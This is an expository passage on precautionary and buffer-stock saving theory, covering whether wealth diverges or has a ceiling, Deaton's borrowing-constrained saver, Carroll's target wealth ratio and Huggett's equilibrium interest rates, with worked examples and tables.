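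They also consider a consumer who can choose among several risky assets. Consumption must go to infinity if at least one portfolio without short sales (bets on a fall in an asset's price) beats the discount rate in the long run, meaning that the product of β and its returns goes to infinity. This is true even if the consumer does not hold that portfolio, because a consumer with access to it who kept consumption finite would be passing up a gain.

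### How slow the divergence can be

None of these theorems shows how fast wealth grows. When βR is above 1, wealth can build up within a few generations. For example, with βR = 1.0185 and ρ = 2, consumption doubles in about 76 years if income is certain. At βR = 1, growth comes only from risk and is far slower.

Angeletos's rule of thumb for that case is that expected consumption growth is about (ρ/2)(σ/m)², where σ is the standard deviation of income and m is cash on hand. With ten times as much cash, an agent's consumption is expected to grow one hundredth as fast. The formula leaves out the value of future earnings, so it overstates growth for a household of moderate wealth.

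A rough calculation that includes future earnings shows how slowly expected consumption rises. Suppose income is 0.5 or 1.5, ρ = 2, R = 1.05 and βR = 1, and a household has cash of about 11.5, enough to consume 1.5 a year. It spends roughly 0.048 of any extra unit per year, so a good or bad year moves its consumption by only 0.024. Absolute prudence at this level is 2, so the Euler equation implies that expected consumption rises by about ½ × 2 × 0.024², or 0.0006 a year. Over a century this adds 0.06, while luck typically moves consumption by about 0.24 in either direction. At that pace, consumption would take some 2,500 years to double, and the pace slows as consumption rises.

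The household may also lose its entire reserve before its wealth grows without limit. Until the reserve runs out, the household's expected marginal utility next year equals its marginal utility this year, which starts at 1/1.5², or 0.44. Marginal utility falls to zero over time if the reserve never runs out. When the reserve does run out, marginal utility is at most 4, its value when the household lives on an income of 0.5. To keep the average at 0.44, the chance of running out must be at least 0.44/4, or 11%. Chamberlain and Wilson prove that this chance is positive under quite general conditions, though with βR = 1 and persistent income risk the reserve can run out only a finite number of times. Wealth can therefore run out and still diverge later when βR = 1, and the divergence would be almost impossible to detect in a single lifetime.

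### Why impatience does not settle the matter

When βR is below 1, the factor (βR)ᵗ shrinks to zero on its own. M then goes to zero whether marginal utility falls, rises moderately or keeps fluctuating, so we cannot infer how consumption behaves from the convergence of M. The proof of divergence no longer works, but that does not prove that wealth is bounded.

The argument against a ceiling also fails when βR = 0.95. In the two-income example, the Euler equation can then hold at a ceiling if a bad year raises marginal utility by about 10.5%. Whether this happens at any level of cash depends on how marginal utility behaves at high consumption.

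Wealth can grow forever even when βR is below 1. In *Some results on "an income fluctuation problem"*, Schechtman and Escudero (1977) constructed an example with independent income draws in which the consumer's wealth goes to infinity with probability one. They also found a condition on the utility function that excludes such cases.

Exponential utility, −e^(−Γc)/Γ, shows how this can happen. Absolute prudence equals Γ at every level of consumption, so the precautionary motive never weakens as the agent grows richer. Angeletos derives the expected yearly change in consumption when income is normally distributed and the agent can borrow:

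ln(βR)/Γ + (Γ/2)a²σ²

Here a is the share of an extra unit of cash that the agent consumes. Impatience makes the first term negative, and risk makes the second positive. Neither term depends on wealth, so their sum stays the same as the agent gets richer. With Γ = 2, σ = 0.5 and R = 1.05, the sum is positive for any βR above 0.9989. An agent with βR = 0.9995 is impatient, but its consumption and wealth still drift upward forever.

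That range is narrow because the agent spreads each year's income shock over its whole future. In Krueger's version, income shocks are permanent and consumption moves one for one with them, so a is in effect 1. A standard deviation of 0.1 is then enough to make savings grow without limit for any βR above 0.98.

Exponential utility describes most people poorly, since it implies that a billionaire would pay as much as a pauper to avoid a given gamble. With the more usual function c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), prudence falls as consumption rises, and impatience can eventually outweigh it. Angeletos reports that long-run wealth is then finite at every interest rate below the discount rate, although proving that wealth has a ceiling takes a separate argument about how a rich saver spends. If income grows, Carroll and Shanker replace this comparison of rates with conditions on growth impatience, which compare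 the agent's patience with the growth of its income.

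## Deaton's impatient saver who cannot borrow (1989–1991)

Models in which wealth grows forever describe few real households. Deaton (1989), in *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, reported that the median American household then owned about $1,000 apart from its home and pension rights, and that households without a bank account were responsible for nearly 30% of the country's consumption. To explain such small reserves, Deaton assumed that the household cannot borrow and that βR is below 1, since wealth diverges when βR is 1 or more. In the model, income is drawn independently each year from the same distribution, which has a positive minimum and a finite maximum. Deaton (1991) published the final version under the same title.

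Without risk, an impatient household would spend its wealth and then live on its income. *Explicit Consumption Functions with Borrowing Constraints* (Roulleau-Pasdeloup, 2025) gives an exact formula for this case when the interest rate is zero and time is continuous. With ρ = 2 and a discount rate of 5%, a household whose wealth equals six years of income starts by spending about 1.65 times its income. It then cuts its spending by 2.5% a year and has no wealth left after 20 years. No explicit formula is known for a positive interest rate, even with certain income, so Deaton had to compute the household's behavior numerically.

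### The spending rule

A household that cannot borrow can spend at most its cash on hand mₜ, so its marginal utility cannot be lower than u′(mₜ). If it keeps something back, the ordinary Euler equation holds. If it spends everything, it would have liked to spend more, and marginal utility today exceeds the value of saving. One equation covers both cases:

u′(cₜ) = max{ u′(mₜ), βR · E[u′(cₜ₊₁)] }

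This equation implies a threshold level of cash, m*. Below m* the household spends everything, and above it the household saves part of the excess. If the household spends everything, it will have only its new income next year. Because income draws are independent, its expected marginal utility next year then does not depend on how much cash it had this year. The value of saving the first unit is therefore fixed, while the value of spending that unit, u′(m), falls as cash rises. The two are equal only at m*.

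Suppose income is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, ρ = 2, R = 1 and β = 0.5. This extreme impatience keeps the arithmetic short because a single bad year empties the reserve. If the household enters next year with nothing saved, its marginal utility will be 4 after a bad year and 0.61 after a good one. The first unit saved is worth half their average, or 1.15, which equals 1/m² when m is 0.93.

A household with no reserve thus spends all of its income in a bad year. In a good year it spends 1.28 and saves 0.22. Further good years raise the reserve to 0.31, then 0.34, and toward a limit of 0.37. If a bad year comes at that point, the household has 0.87 in cash. This is below the threshold, so it spends it all, which is still far more than the 0.5 it would have had without a reserve.

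For realistic parameters, Deaton worked backward from a last year in which the household spends everything. He used the equation above to find the best spending rule for each earlier year in turn. Because βR is below 1, the difference between successive rules shrinks with each step, and they converge to a single rule for an infinite horizon. Each calculation took 5 to 20 minutes on a personal computer of the time.

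### A small reserve goes a long way

Deaton's main simulation drew 200 years of income from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The interest rate was 5%, the discount rate 10% and ρ was 3. The standard deviation of consumption was 4.9, about half that of income. *Household Saving in LDCs* (Deaton 1992), which applies the model to farmers in poor countries, reports that the household smoothed consumption this much with average assets of only 7, less than a month's income, and that its assets rarely exceeded 10. Assets repeatedly fell to zero, although the household held some in most years.

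The reserve stays small because holding it is costly. A unit saved becomes 1.05 units next year, but the household values each of those at 1/1.10 of a unit today, so holding a unit for a year has an implicit cost of about 4.5%. An average reserve of 7 therefore costs the household roughly 0.3 a year. In return, the reserve halves the standard deviation of consumption, which is worth about 1.1 a year to a household with ρ = 3, by the usual approximation for small risks.

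The gain is still modest. Deaton calculated that a household that always spends exactly its income would make a one-time payment of about 10, a tenth of a year's income, to learn the best rule. A much simpler rule, spending all cash up to average income and 30% of anything above it, does almost as well. A household that never spends more than average income ends up worse off than one that saves nothing, because its wealth grows without limit and, for someone this impatient, the extra security is not worth the lost consumption.

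The household can always prevent a spending spike by saving more, but once its savings run out, it cannot soften another bad year. Consumption can therefore fall far below its usual level but does not rise as far above it. About once in twenty years, the simulated household would have been willing to pay 30% interest on a loan, and the rate it would accept can be well above 100%.

Deaton also let the household borrow up to 10 from a moneylender at 25% interest. It seldom borrowed, but its worst years became much milder, and it held a smaller reserve because it could borrow if needed. The size of the buffer therefore depends on what else the household can fall back on, as well as on its income risk and impatience.

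### When bad years come together

Most incomes are persistent, although independent draws may suit a farmer whose harvest depends on the weather. To study persistence, Deaton let part of any departure from average income carry over to the next year, so that an autocorrelation of 0.7 means 70% carries over. These simulations used ρ = 2, an interest rate of 2% and a discount rate of 5%.

| Autocorrelation of income | Standard deviation of income | Standard deviation of consumption | Ratio |
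|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 0.94 |

Saving works best when good years tend to be followed by bad ones, as they may be for a farmer with tree crops. The farmer can then save part of a large harvest for the smaller one that is likely to follow. When bad years cluster, a household needs a larger reserve to get through them, and an impatient household is unwilling to put off enough spending to build it. Once a slump has begun, a household whose cash is low enough spends all of it, even when it knows that more bad years are likely.

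At the extreme, income follows a random walk in proportional terms, so that each year's income is last year's multiplied by a random growth factor z. A good or bad year then changes expected income permanently. Consider a household with no wealth that plans to spend exactly its income both this year and next. Relative to a unit spent now, a unit saved is worth

βR · E[z^(−ρ)]

If this is below 1, the household saves nothing, even in an exceptionally good year, because current income does not appear in the expression. Deaton proved that assets stay at zero once they reach it. In every simulation, they fell to zero within a few years from any starting level, and Deaton conjectured that this happens in general.

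A household whose income follows a random walk has no temporary fall in income to prepare for. A bad year permanently lowers its expected income but does not change its expected income growth. Because it could not borrow, the household was already spending less than it wanted, so it spends any extra income.

This result requires risk to be moderate relative to growth and impatience. With ρ = 2, an interest rate of 2%, a discount rate of 5%, and income growth averaging 2% with a standard deviation of 10%, a saved unit is worth 0.95 and the household saves nothing. If income growth instead averages zero with a standard deviation of 15%, a saved unit is worth 1.02 and the household would gain by saving. Deaton assumes a value below 1 in his analysis of the random walk.

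In another version, the economy switches between booms and slumps that tend to last. The household starts saving when a slump begins, because it expects its income to fall further, and spends those savings as soon as a boom arrives. Aggregate American saving moves the other way, so Deaton concluded that a single household receiving the nation's total labor income could not represent the economy.

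Individual incomes change both temporarily and permanently, and the temporary changes give consumers a reason to hold a buffer again. Deaton simulated incomes with roughly equal proportions of the two and 2% average growth. The standard deviation was 0.13 for consumption growth and 0.17 for income growth. He set the income shocks well below an estimate from American earnings data because he thought measurement error had inflated it. If the estimate was right, most American earners would save so much as a precaution that a ban on borrowing would hardly affect them.

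### Why wealth has a ceiling

Impatience alone does not prove that wealth is bounded, as the analysis of patient savers showed. A proof must also establish how a rich household responds to a bad year.

Income is again 0.5 or 1.5 and ρ = 2, but βR is now a more moderate 0.95. If the household's cash does not fall after a good year, its consumption does not fall either, because households with more cash consume more. Its marginal utility after a good year is then no higher than it is now, so the Euler equation can hold only if marginal utility is at least 10.5% higher after a bad year than after a good one. With ρ = 2, this means consumption must be at least 4.9% lower after the bad year.

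But the two incomes differ by only one unit. A household with one unit less cash reduces its consumption by at most one unit, because it reduces its saving too. One unit is 4.9% of about 20.5, so a household that consumes more than that can satisfy the Euler equation only if its cash falls even after a good year. The true ceiling is far lower, because a rich household spreads the loss from a bad year over its whole future and barely changes its consumption.

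The same reasoning explains why impatience eventually outweighs precaution. The precautionary premium, the proportion by which risk raises expected marginal utility, is about ½ρ(ρ + 1)v², where v is the standard deviation of next year's consumption divided by its average. With ρ = 3, the premium is 6% when v is 10% and 0.06% when v is 1%. In Deaton's main calibration, impatience reduces the value of a saved unit by 4.5% at every level of wealth, so a household living from paycheck to paycheck has a reason to save that a rich household lacks.

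The argument requires absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, to approach zero as consumption grows, so that a fall in consumption of fixed size changes marginal utility by an ever smaller proportion. Schechtman and Escudero obtained their bound under the stronger assumption that relative risk aversion approaches a constant at high consumption. Açıkgöz (2016), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Stationary Equilibrium in Bewley Economies*, proves that wealth has a ceiling under the weaker condition, for any income process that moves between a finite number of levels. Persistent income shocks may therefore make the buffer larger or less useful, but they cannot remove the ceiling in this setting.

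Stachurski and Toda (2018), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, show how quickly a rich household's wealth shrinks. If relative risk aversion stays bounded and R is at least 1, then at high enough wealth

mₜ₊₁ ≤ κmₜ + yₜ₊₁

where κ can be any number between (βR)^(1/ρ) and 1. For Deaton's main calibration the lower end of this range is 0.985, so a very rich household loses up to about 1.5% of its cash each year before its new income arrives. If R is below 1, κ can simply be R, because decay shrinks the reserve even if the household spends none of it.

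The inequality also shows that when income has no maximum, a large enough income can push wealth past any proposed ceiling, but the excess shrinks afterward. Stachurski and Toda prove that the probability of extreme wealth in this case declines at least as fast as the probability of extreme income.

### When the precautionary premium never fades

Exponential utility, −e^(−Γc)/Γ, violates the condition. A one-unit fall in consumption multiplies marginal utility by e^Γ whether the household consumes 1 unit or 1,000. The ceiling argument therefore fails for the impatient savers with exponential utility whose wealth drifts upward forever.

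Such savers also treat extra wealth differently from Deaton's household. Johns Hopkins University's lecture notes *Consumption with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion (CARA) Utility* point out as a peculiarity that an exponential-utility consumer spends exactly the interest on additional wealth, however impatient it is. At an interest rate of 5%, another 100 units of wealth earn 5 units, and the consumer spends all 5. A rich household with Deaton's utility function and parameters spends about 6.5 units, taking the extra 1.5 from the principal, which gradually pulls its wealth back down.

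Wang's *Caballero Meets Bewley* gives a saving formula that covers persistent income. Suppose average income is 1, yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, Γ = 3 and the interest rate is 5%. When 90% of each shock carries over to the next year, wealth drifts upward if βR is above 0.995, compared with 0.9999 when income is independent from year to year. A household with ordinary impatience would run down its wealth in either case.

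Wang's household can borrow, subject only to a limit on how fast its debt grows. Açıkgöz notes that a household's assets can grow to infinity even when it cannot borrow, if its earnings are random enough.

Wang also considers an economy in which such households lend to one another and the interest rate adjusts until total saving is zero. Precaution and impatience then cancel exactly for every household, but no household has a wealth target. If incomes are independent over time, each household's wealth follows a random walk, rising after good years and falling after bad ones, with no tendency to return to any particular level.

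## Carroll's target wealth ratio (1992–2009)

Deaton's model kept the household out of debt by forbidding it to borrow. In 1992 Christopher Carroll dropped the ban and instead gave the household a small chance of earning nothing in any given year. That risk is enough to stop even an impatient household from borrowing. It also produces a target ratio of wealth to income, which the household moves back toward after good or bad luck.

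Carroll based the income risk on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. As he later summarized the findings, each household has a permanent income, what it would earn in a year without temporary luck. Permanent income grows by about 3% a year (G = 1.03) during the prime earning years, but it also moves up or down at random, with a standard deviation of perhaps 10% a year. Actual income is permanent income multiplied by a temporary shock that averages 1 and usually has a standard deviation of about 10%. But in one year out of 200, the household earns essentially nothing, typically because of unemployment, illness or disability.

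### Why the household will not borrow

Take a household with ρ = 2, two years to live, no impatience and no interest. It earns 1 this year and expects 1.5 next year. If next year's income were certain, it would borrow 0.25 and consume 1.25 in both years. Now suppose there is one chance in 200 that the income never arrives. A household in debt, or with no savings, would then have nothing to consume, which it must avoid at any cost. It therefore saves some amount s, which solves

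1/(1 − s)² = 0.995/(1.5 + s)² + 0.005/s²

The solution is s = 0.08. The consumer would borrow without the one-in-200 risk but saves with it, and that event accounts for about two thirds of the value of the last unit saved.

If the risk is only one in 20,000, the household saves 0.009. It saves less as the risk falls, but it never borrows. In the limit it saves nothing, like a household that wants to borrow but cannot. Carroll notes that, in general, behavior becomes identical to behavior under a ban on borrowing as the probability of zero income approaches zero. The household has the same fear of zero income in every earlier year.

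Carroll acknowledged that a borrowing limit that depends on rare disasters may seem implausible, but argued that a minimum income only moves the limit. If income could never fall below 30% of its permanent level, the household would hold its buffer above the largest debt it could be sure of repaying, instead of above zero. That debt can be very large. With 4% interest and no income growth, the minimum income would cover the interest on a debt of 7.5 years' permanent income. Carroll's household therefore stays out of debt largely because it might earn nothing.

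### The target and its equation

With the utility function c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), a household with twice the cash on hand and twice the permanent income optimally consumes exactly twice as much. So only the ratio of cash on hand to permanent income matters, as Friedman had suggested. From here on, m and c stand for cash on hand and consumption, each divided by permanent income.

Leave out the permanent shocks for now, so that permanent income simply grows by the factor G. Dividing the household's budget by next year's permanent income gives

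mₜ₊₁ = (mₜ − cₜ)R/G + εₜ₊₁

where ε is the temporary shock. Income growth makes existing savings smaller relative to income, which is why R is divided by G. At 4% interest and 3% growth, a saved unit becomes 1.04 units but only 1.0097 units relative to income.

The household follows a fixed spending rule c(m), and ε averages 1. Target wealth is the value of m at which the household expects to have the same m next year:

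m = (m − c(m))R/G + 1

Solving for consumption gives c(m) = 1 + (1 − G/R)(m − 1). At the target, the household spends its permanent income plus any return beyond what it needs to keep its wealth growing as fast as its income. With a reserve of a few months' income, this extra spending is less than 1% of income.

The equation would be of little use if it had no solution or several, or if households drifted away from the solution. To see why they don't, compare two households whose cash differs by one unit. The richer one consumes more by c′(m), the marginal propensity to consume, and therefore expects to have

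(1 − c′(m))R/G

more cash next year. Without risk, the marginal propensity to consume would be 1 − (Rβ)^(1/ρ)/R. Risk raises it, as Carroll and Kimball proved in 1996. The difference between the two households next year is therefore expected to be smaller than (Rβ)^(1/ρ)/G. This is below 1 if the household satisfies growth impatience, which requires the absolute patience factor (Rβ)^(1/ρ) to be below G.

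A household with no cash expects to have 1 unit next year. Each extra unit of cash today adds less than one unit to expected cash next year, by at least a fixed margin, so the expected increase must reach zero at some level of m. Cash is expected to fall at every higher level, so this target is unique and stable. A similar argument applies with permanent shocks, but it requires an adjusted impatience condition.

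### Why a small reserve makes people spend windfalls

Carroll's standard calibration uses ρ = 2, β = 0.96 and R = 1.04. If this household were certain that its income would grow by 3% a year forever, its future earnings would be worth 104 years of current income. It would spend about four times its annual income and borrow the difference. The risk of earning nothing rules this out, so precaution greatly reduces its spending.

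The effect is largest for households with little cash. When such a household receives an extra unit of cash, it can spend some of it directly, and because the unit also makes it safer, it can hold back less to rebuild its reserve. The same unit makes a rich household only slightly safer. The spending rule is therefore concave, steep at low levels of cash and flatter as cash rises.

As wealth grows, the share of future consumption paid for by labor income shrinks toward zero, and income risk matters less and less. The marginal propensity to consume then approaches 0.04, its value under certainty. In Carroll's simulated population it averages 0.33, so households on average spend a third of a small windfall within a year. Friedman had given the same figure in 1963, while models that ignored risk implied 5% or less.

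The steep slope also determines how fast households return to the target. With a marginal propensity to consume of 0.33, about 68% of the gap between actual and target cash remains after a year, and half the gap closes in less than two years.

### Why consumption grows as fast as income

In models without risk, only the interest rate and the consumer's preferences determine how fast consumption grows. In *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1996; published as a journal article in 1997), Carroll concluded that buffer-stock savers' average consumption instead grows as fast as their average income, whatever their preferences.

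An approximation to the Euler equation shows how tastes drop out. Let g be the growth rate of consumption. For moderate values of g, the Euler equation implies

E[g] ≈ ln(βR)/ρ + ½(ρ + 1) · E[g²]

The term ln(βR)/ρ is the rate of consumption growth the household would choose without risk. The term with g² is the effect of precaution. It is large when the household has little wealth, because bad luck would then force a deep cut in consumption.

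Near the target, the ratio of consumption to permanent income is roughly constant, so consumption must grow at about the same rate as income. The precautionary term must make up the difference between income growth and ln(βR)/ρ, the growth rate of consumption without risk. In Carroll's calibration, consumption would fall by 0.08% a year without risk while income grows by 3%, so precaution has to add about 3.1 percentage points to consumption growth.

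Wealth adjusts to make this happen. A household that becomes more patient wants faster consumption growth, so it spends less and builds up wealth. The added wealth weakens its precautionary motive, and the household stops accumulating when the weaker motive exactly offsets its greater patience. It ends up with more wealth but the same consumption growth.

Carroll also argues, without relying on an approximation, that if a household has a target ratio of wealth to income, its consumption must grow as fast as its income in the long run. If consumption grew more slowly forever, it would become a negligible share of income and the wealth ratio would grow without bound. If it grew faster forever, the household's debt would grow without bound relative to its income. In the simulations, total consumption grew by 3%, 2% and 0% a year when income grew at those rates.

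This result undermines a common way of estimating ρ. Without risk, consumption growth rises by 1/ρ percentage points for each percentage-point rise in the interest rate, so economists have tried to estimate ρ by comparing consumption growth at different interest rates. In *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, Carroll and Toche (2009) imagine countries with different interest rates but the same income growth, all populated by buffer-stock savers near their targets. Consumption grows equally fast in all of them. A researcher would find that the interest rate has no effect and might wrongly conclude that people are unwilling to shift consumption over time. The comparison omits the precautionary term, which differs between the countries by just enough to offset the interest rate's effect.

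### How large the buffer is

Carroll's 2001 simulations leave out permanent shocks and double the standard deviation of the temporary shock to 20% to compensate. The table shows average wealth across the whole population, in years of permanent income. This average should be close to the target but need not equal it. In the versions where income never falls below half its permanent level, it has a 5% chance of falling to half.

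| Income growth | Income may be zero, no ban on borrowing | Income at least half, no borrowing allowed | Income at least half, debt of up to 0.3 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.43 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| 2% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0% | 2.26 | 2.28 | 1.94 |

With 3% growth, households that risk earning nothing hold about five months' income on average. Replacing that risk with a ban on borrowing lowers the average by about two months' income. Letting households borrow up to 0.3 of a year's income lowers it by roughly another 0.3, because they stay nearly as far above the new limit as they did above zero. The average marginal propensity to consume hardly changes, at 0.33 in the version with zero-income risk and 0.36 in the other two. Carroll concluded that average behavior depends mainly on how impatient consumers are and very little on whether lenders constrain them. The versions do differ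 in how many households have exactly zero wealth. With 3% growth, 7% do when borrowing is banned, and none do when they risk earning nothing.

Income growth matters far more. A household that expects to be richer later wants to spend some of that income now, so growth has the same effect as impatience. With zero growth, the absolute patience factor of 0.9992 is barely below the growth factor G = 1, and average wealth is five times as high as with 3% growth. The marginal propensity to consume drops to 0.06, and a household needs about 26 years to close half of any gap between its wealth and the target. The target still exists, but it has little influence on wealth within a working life.

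Carroll also calculated how much households with 3% income growth would cut their spending if they learned that their income would grow by only 2% from then on. They would cut it as if they discounted future income at 39% a year, because they had been too cautious to spend much of that income in advance. Friedman had put this discount rate at about 33%.

These figures come from a spending rule for people whose income grows steadily until they die. When Carroll used a realistic path of lifetime income instead, he found that the rule describes behavior well until about age 50. *Age Consumption/Income Profiles In Data and Theory*, a set of notes from the open-source economic modeling project Econ-ARK, reproduces figures from the 1997 article and puts the end of buffer-stock saving at 10 to 15 years before retirement. After that, people save mainly for old age.

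Because the target is a ratio of wealth to income, a household does not immediately spend all of a permanent raise. Suppose a household at its target, with a reserve of 0.43 of its income, gets a permanent raise of 10%. Its target ratio stays the same, but its wealth is now 0.39 of its higher income, so it saves some of the raise to rebuild the ratio. With a marginal propensity to consume of 0.33, it increases its spending by about 8.6% of its old income instead of 10%.

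Carroll (2001), in *Precautionary Saving and the Marginal Propensity to Consume out of Permanent Income*, found that households immediately spend between 75% and 92% of a permanent change in income for a wide range of plausible parameters. In Deaton's model with only permanent shocks, a household without wealth spends all of it. Carroll also strengthened Deaton's conjecture that assets in that model always run down to zero. Under Deaton's impatience condition, expected assets fall from any positive level, so they cannot settle above zero. A long enough run of falls in permanent income could still delay assets reaching zero, because each fall raises assets relative to income.

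### A target in closed form

In these models only a computer can find the spending rule c(m), and therefore the target. Carroll and Toche simplified the risk until they could write the target as a formula. An employed worker faces the same chance q of losing the job in every period. The loss is permanent, and the worker never earns anything again. No uncertainty remains after that, so the former worker consumes a fixed share of wealth each period:

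κ = 1 − (Rβ)^(1/ρ)/R

Carroll and Jeanne (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Precautionary Reserves, Net Foreign Assets*, use nearly the same model and derive the target in a few lines. Let s be the worker's wealth just before payday, relative to income, so that target cash on hand is s + 1. Let Γ be the income growth factor of a worker who keeps the job. At the target, the worker consumes c while employed and would consume κs after losing the job. The Euler equation becomes

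Γ^ρ/(βR) = 1 − q + q · (c/κs)^ρ

The ratio c/κs measures how many times higher consumption is with a job than without one. Calling it J and solving gives

J = [1 + (Γ^ρ/(βR) − 1)/q]^(1/ρ)

The budget supplies another condition. For s to stay constant, the worker must consume c = 1 − (Γ/R − 1)s. Since c also equals κsJ, the target is

s = 1/(Γ/R − 1 + κJ)

This numerical example uses the quarterly values from Econ-ARK's code for this model: q = 0.00625, β = 0.975, R = 1.01, G = 1.0025 and ρ = 2.5. The job lasts 160 quarters, or 40 years, on average. Carroll and Toche assume that pay grows faster for workers who keep their jobs, so that a higher risk of job loss does not reduce expected income. This makes Γ = G/(1 − q) = 1.0088.

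The absolute patience factor is 0.9939, so κ = 0.0160. Next, Γ^ρ/(βR) is 1.0380, which gives J = (1 + 0.0380/0.00625)^0.4 = 2.19. The target is then

s = 1/(−0.0012 + 0.0349) = 29.6

The worker aims for wealth equal to 29.6 quarters of income, or 7.4 years. This is far more than the five months in Carroll's simulations because the worker has to live on it forever after losing the job. Carroll and Jeanne note that the job loss could equally represent retirement. Even with this much wealth, consumption falls by 54% when the job ends.

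The result about growth also holds exactly in this example. Without risk, the worker's consumption would shrink by 0.6% a quarter. The risk of job loss adds 1.5 percentage points to its growth rate, so consumption grows by 0.9% a quarter, the same rate as the income of a worker who stays employed.

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following targets:

| Change from the example | Target wealth, in quarters of income |
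|---|---|
| None | 29.6 |
| Job-loss risk doubled, pay growth on the job unchanged | 37.4 |
| Job-loss risk doubled, pay growth on the job raised to compensate | 27.5 |
| More patience (β = 0.98) | 35.9 |
| Faster income growth (G = 1.005) | 26.2 |
| Higher risk aversion (ρ = 5) | 51.0 |

Patience raises the target and income growth lowers it, as in Carroll's simulations. The effect of risk depends on whether pay growth changes with it. Carroll and Jeanne hold pay growth on the job fixed, and in their model more risk always raises the target, partly because it also lowers the worker's expected future income. Carroll and Toche compensate the worker for more risk with faster pay growth, which lowers the target. They warn that this can outweigh the direct effect of risk, as it does in this example.

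Carroll and Toche describe a higher interest rate as raising the target, but Carroll and Jeanne show that this is certain only if ρ is at most 1, because a higher rate rewards saving but also lets a given amount of wealth support more consumption. In the example, raising R from 1.01 to 1.0125 while keeping Γ fixed increases the target from 29.6 to 29.8. With ρ = 5, the same change lowers it from 51.0 to 49.7.

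Carroll and Jeanne built their model to explain why fast-growing developing countries tend to send capital abroad. In the formula, faster growth lowers target wealth, which at first makes these outflows more puzzling. They suggest that rapid development may also expose individuals to more risk, such as long spells without work. In the worked example, raising G to 1.005 while doubling the risk of job loss (with Γ rising only as much as in the growth row of the table) increases the target from 29.6 to 32.7 quarters, so the added risk more than offsets the effect of growth.

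## What happens when everyone saves for safety (from 1993)

The household models above take the return on saving, R, as given. Without income growth, wealth in these models has a ceiling only if βR is below 1. A single household is too small to affect R, but a whole population saving for safety does affect it, because somebody has to borrow what the savers lend or put it to productive use. In the early 1990s economists found that the resulting return is always below 1/β, so households end up impatient relative to the return because their own saving has pushed it down.

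### Why the return must be below 1/β

If the population is large and each household's luck is independent of the others', the share of households at each level of wealth can stay the same from year to year, even as individual households grow richer or poorer. Economists call this a stationary equilibrium.

Wieland, in *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)*, a set of course notes, gives a short argument about the return in such an economy. For a household that faces a borrowing limit, the Euler equation is

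u′(cₜ) = βR · E[u′(cₜ₊₁)] + μₜ

where μₜ is zero for a household that can spend as much as it likes and positive for one that would borrow more if it could. Now average over the whole population. Because the distribution does not change, average marginal utility is the same number U this year and next. Writing M for the average of μ gives U = βR · U + M, or

βR = 1 − M/U

If some households are at their borrowing limit, M is positive and βR is below 1. If none ever reached it, βR would have to equal 1. Chamberlain and Wilson proved that wealth then grows without bound, so its distribution could not stay the same.

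The argument also works when everyone's income grows by a factor G each year. Average marginal utility falls by a factor of G^ρ a year, and the same steps show that βR must be below G^ρ. This is the growth impatience condition, which Carroll's households had to satisfy to have a target. With β = 0.96, ρ = 2 and growth of 1.8%, the condition holds for any interest rate up to just under 8%.

If some households are more patient than others, the return has to be below 1/β even for the most patient group. A single newcomer can be a temporary exception. If R is 1.03, a household with β = 0.98 has a βR of 1.009, so it keeps accumulating wealth while the return stays at that level. The return falls once the household owns a large enough share of the economy's wealth to affect it.

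### Huggett's credit economy

Huggett (1990), in *The Risk-Free Rate in Heterogeneous-Agent, Incomplete-Insurance Economies*, wanted to explain why the safe real interest rate in the United States had averaged less than 1% over the previous century. Standard models predicted a much higher rate because they treated the economy as one representative household whose consumption grows steadily and who would like to spend some of that growth early. In *Introduction to incomplete markets*, Edmond shows that with β = 0.96 and consumption growth of 1.8%, such a model implies an interest rate of about 6% when ρ is 1 and 40% when ρ is 20.

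Huggett's economy has many households, no growth and no capital. The consumption good is perishable, and the only asset is a loan to another household. Savings therefore average exactly zero, since one household's reserve is another's debt. If households want to build up reserves as a group, the interest rate falls until enough of them prefer to borrow.

In an extreme case, nobody is allowed to borrow. Let income be 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance, and let ρ = 2. With no borrowers there can be no lenders, so everyone has to consume exactly what they earn. A household that has just earned 1.1 has a marginal utility of 0.83 and expects it to be 1.03 next year, so it will want to save unless βR is 0.80 or less. With β = 0.96, the return on saving has to be −16% or lower for that household not to want to save.

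The households in Huggett's own model can borrow up to a limit. They earn 1 when employed and 0.1 when not, and each period lasts two months. An employed household has a 7.5% chance of losing its job each period, and an unemployed one has a 50% chance of finding work, so the average spell without work lasts 17 weeks. With these numbers, the standard deviation of annual earnings is 20% of the mean. The annual discount factor is 0.96, so without risk the interest rate would be about 4%. Huggett found the rate with risk by trial and error. He guessed a rate, computed the best saving rule and the resulting distribution of wealth, and adjusted the guess until average savings were zero.

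The published version of the article appeared in 1993 with somewhat different results, which Edmond reproduces.

| Credit limit, in years of average income | 1990 version, ρ = 1.5 | 1993 version, ρ = 1.5 | 1990 version, ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | −7.4% | −7.1% | −23% |
| 0.76 | 1.2% | 2.3% | −4.5% |
| 1.13 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.51 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Both versions show that when credit is tight, households rely more on their own savings, and only a low or negative rate stops them from trying to save more than others will borrow. The versions differ most, by 1.1 percentage points, at the limit of 0.76. Huggett had warned in 1990 that the size of the computational error was unknown, and that at this limit the balance of saving and borrowing shifted noticeably with a coarser grid of wealth levels.

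Higher risk aversion lowers the interest rate here but raises it in Edmond's formula for a growing economy. Precaution therefore lowers the rate, as Huggett needed, but probably not by enough. According to Edmond, Huggett's preferred limit was one year's income, and the published rates for the limits on either side of it are 2.3% and 3.4%. Huggett also acknowledged that the rate is not dramatically below the riskless benchmark at every feasible limit.

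The most negative rates are possible only because households have no other way to save. If they could store goods and lose only 2% a year to decay, nobody would lend at −7%. Households would store goods instead, and as a group they would accumulate a real stock.

### Aiyagari's supply and demand for capital

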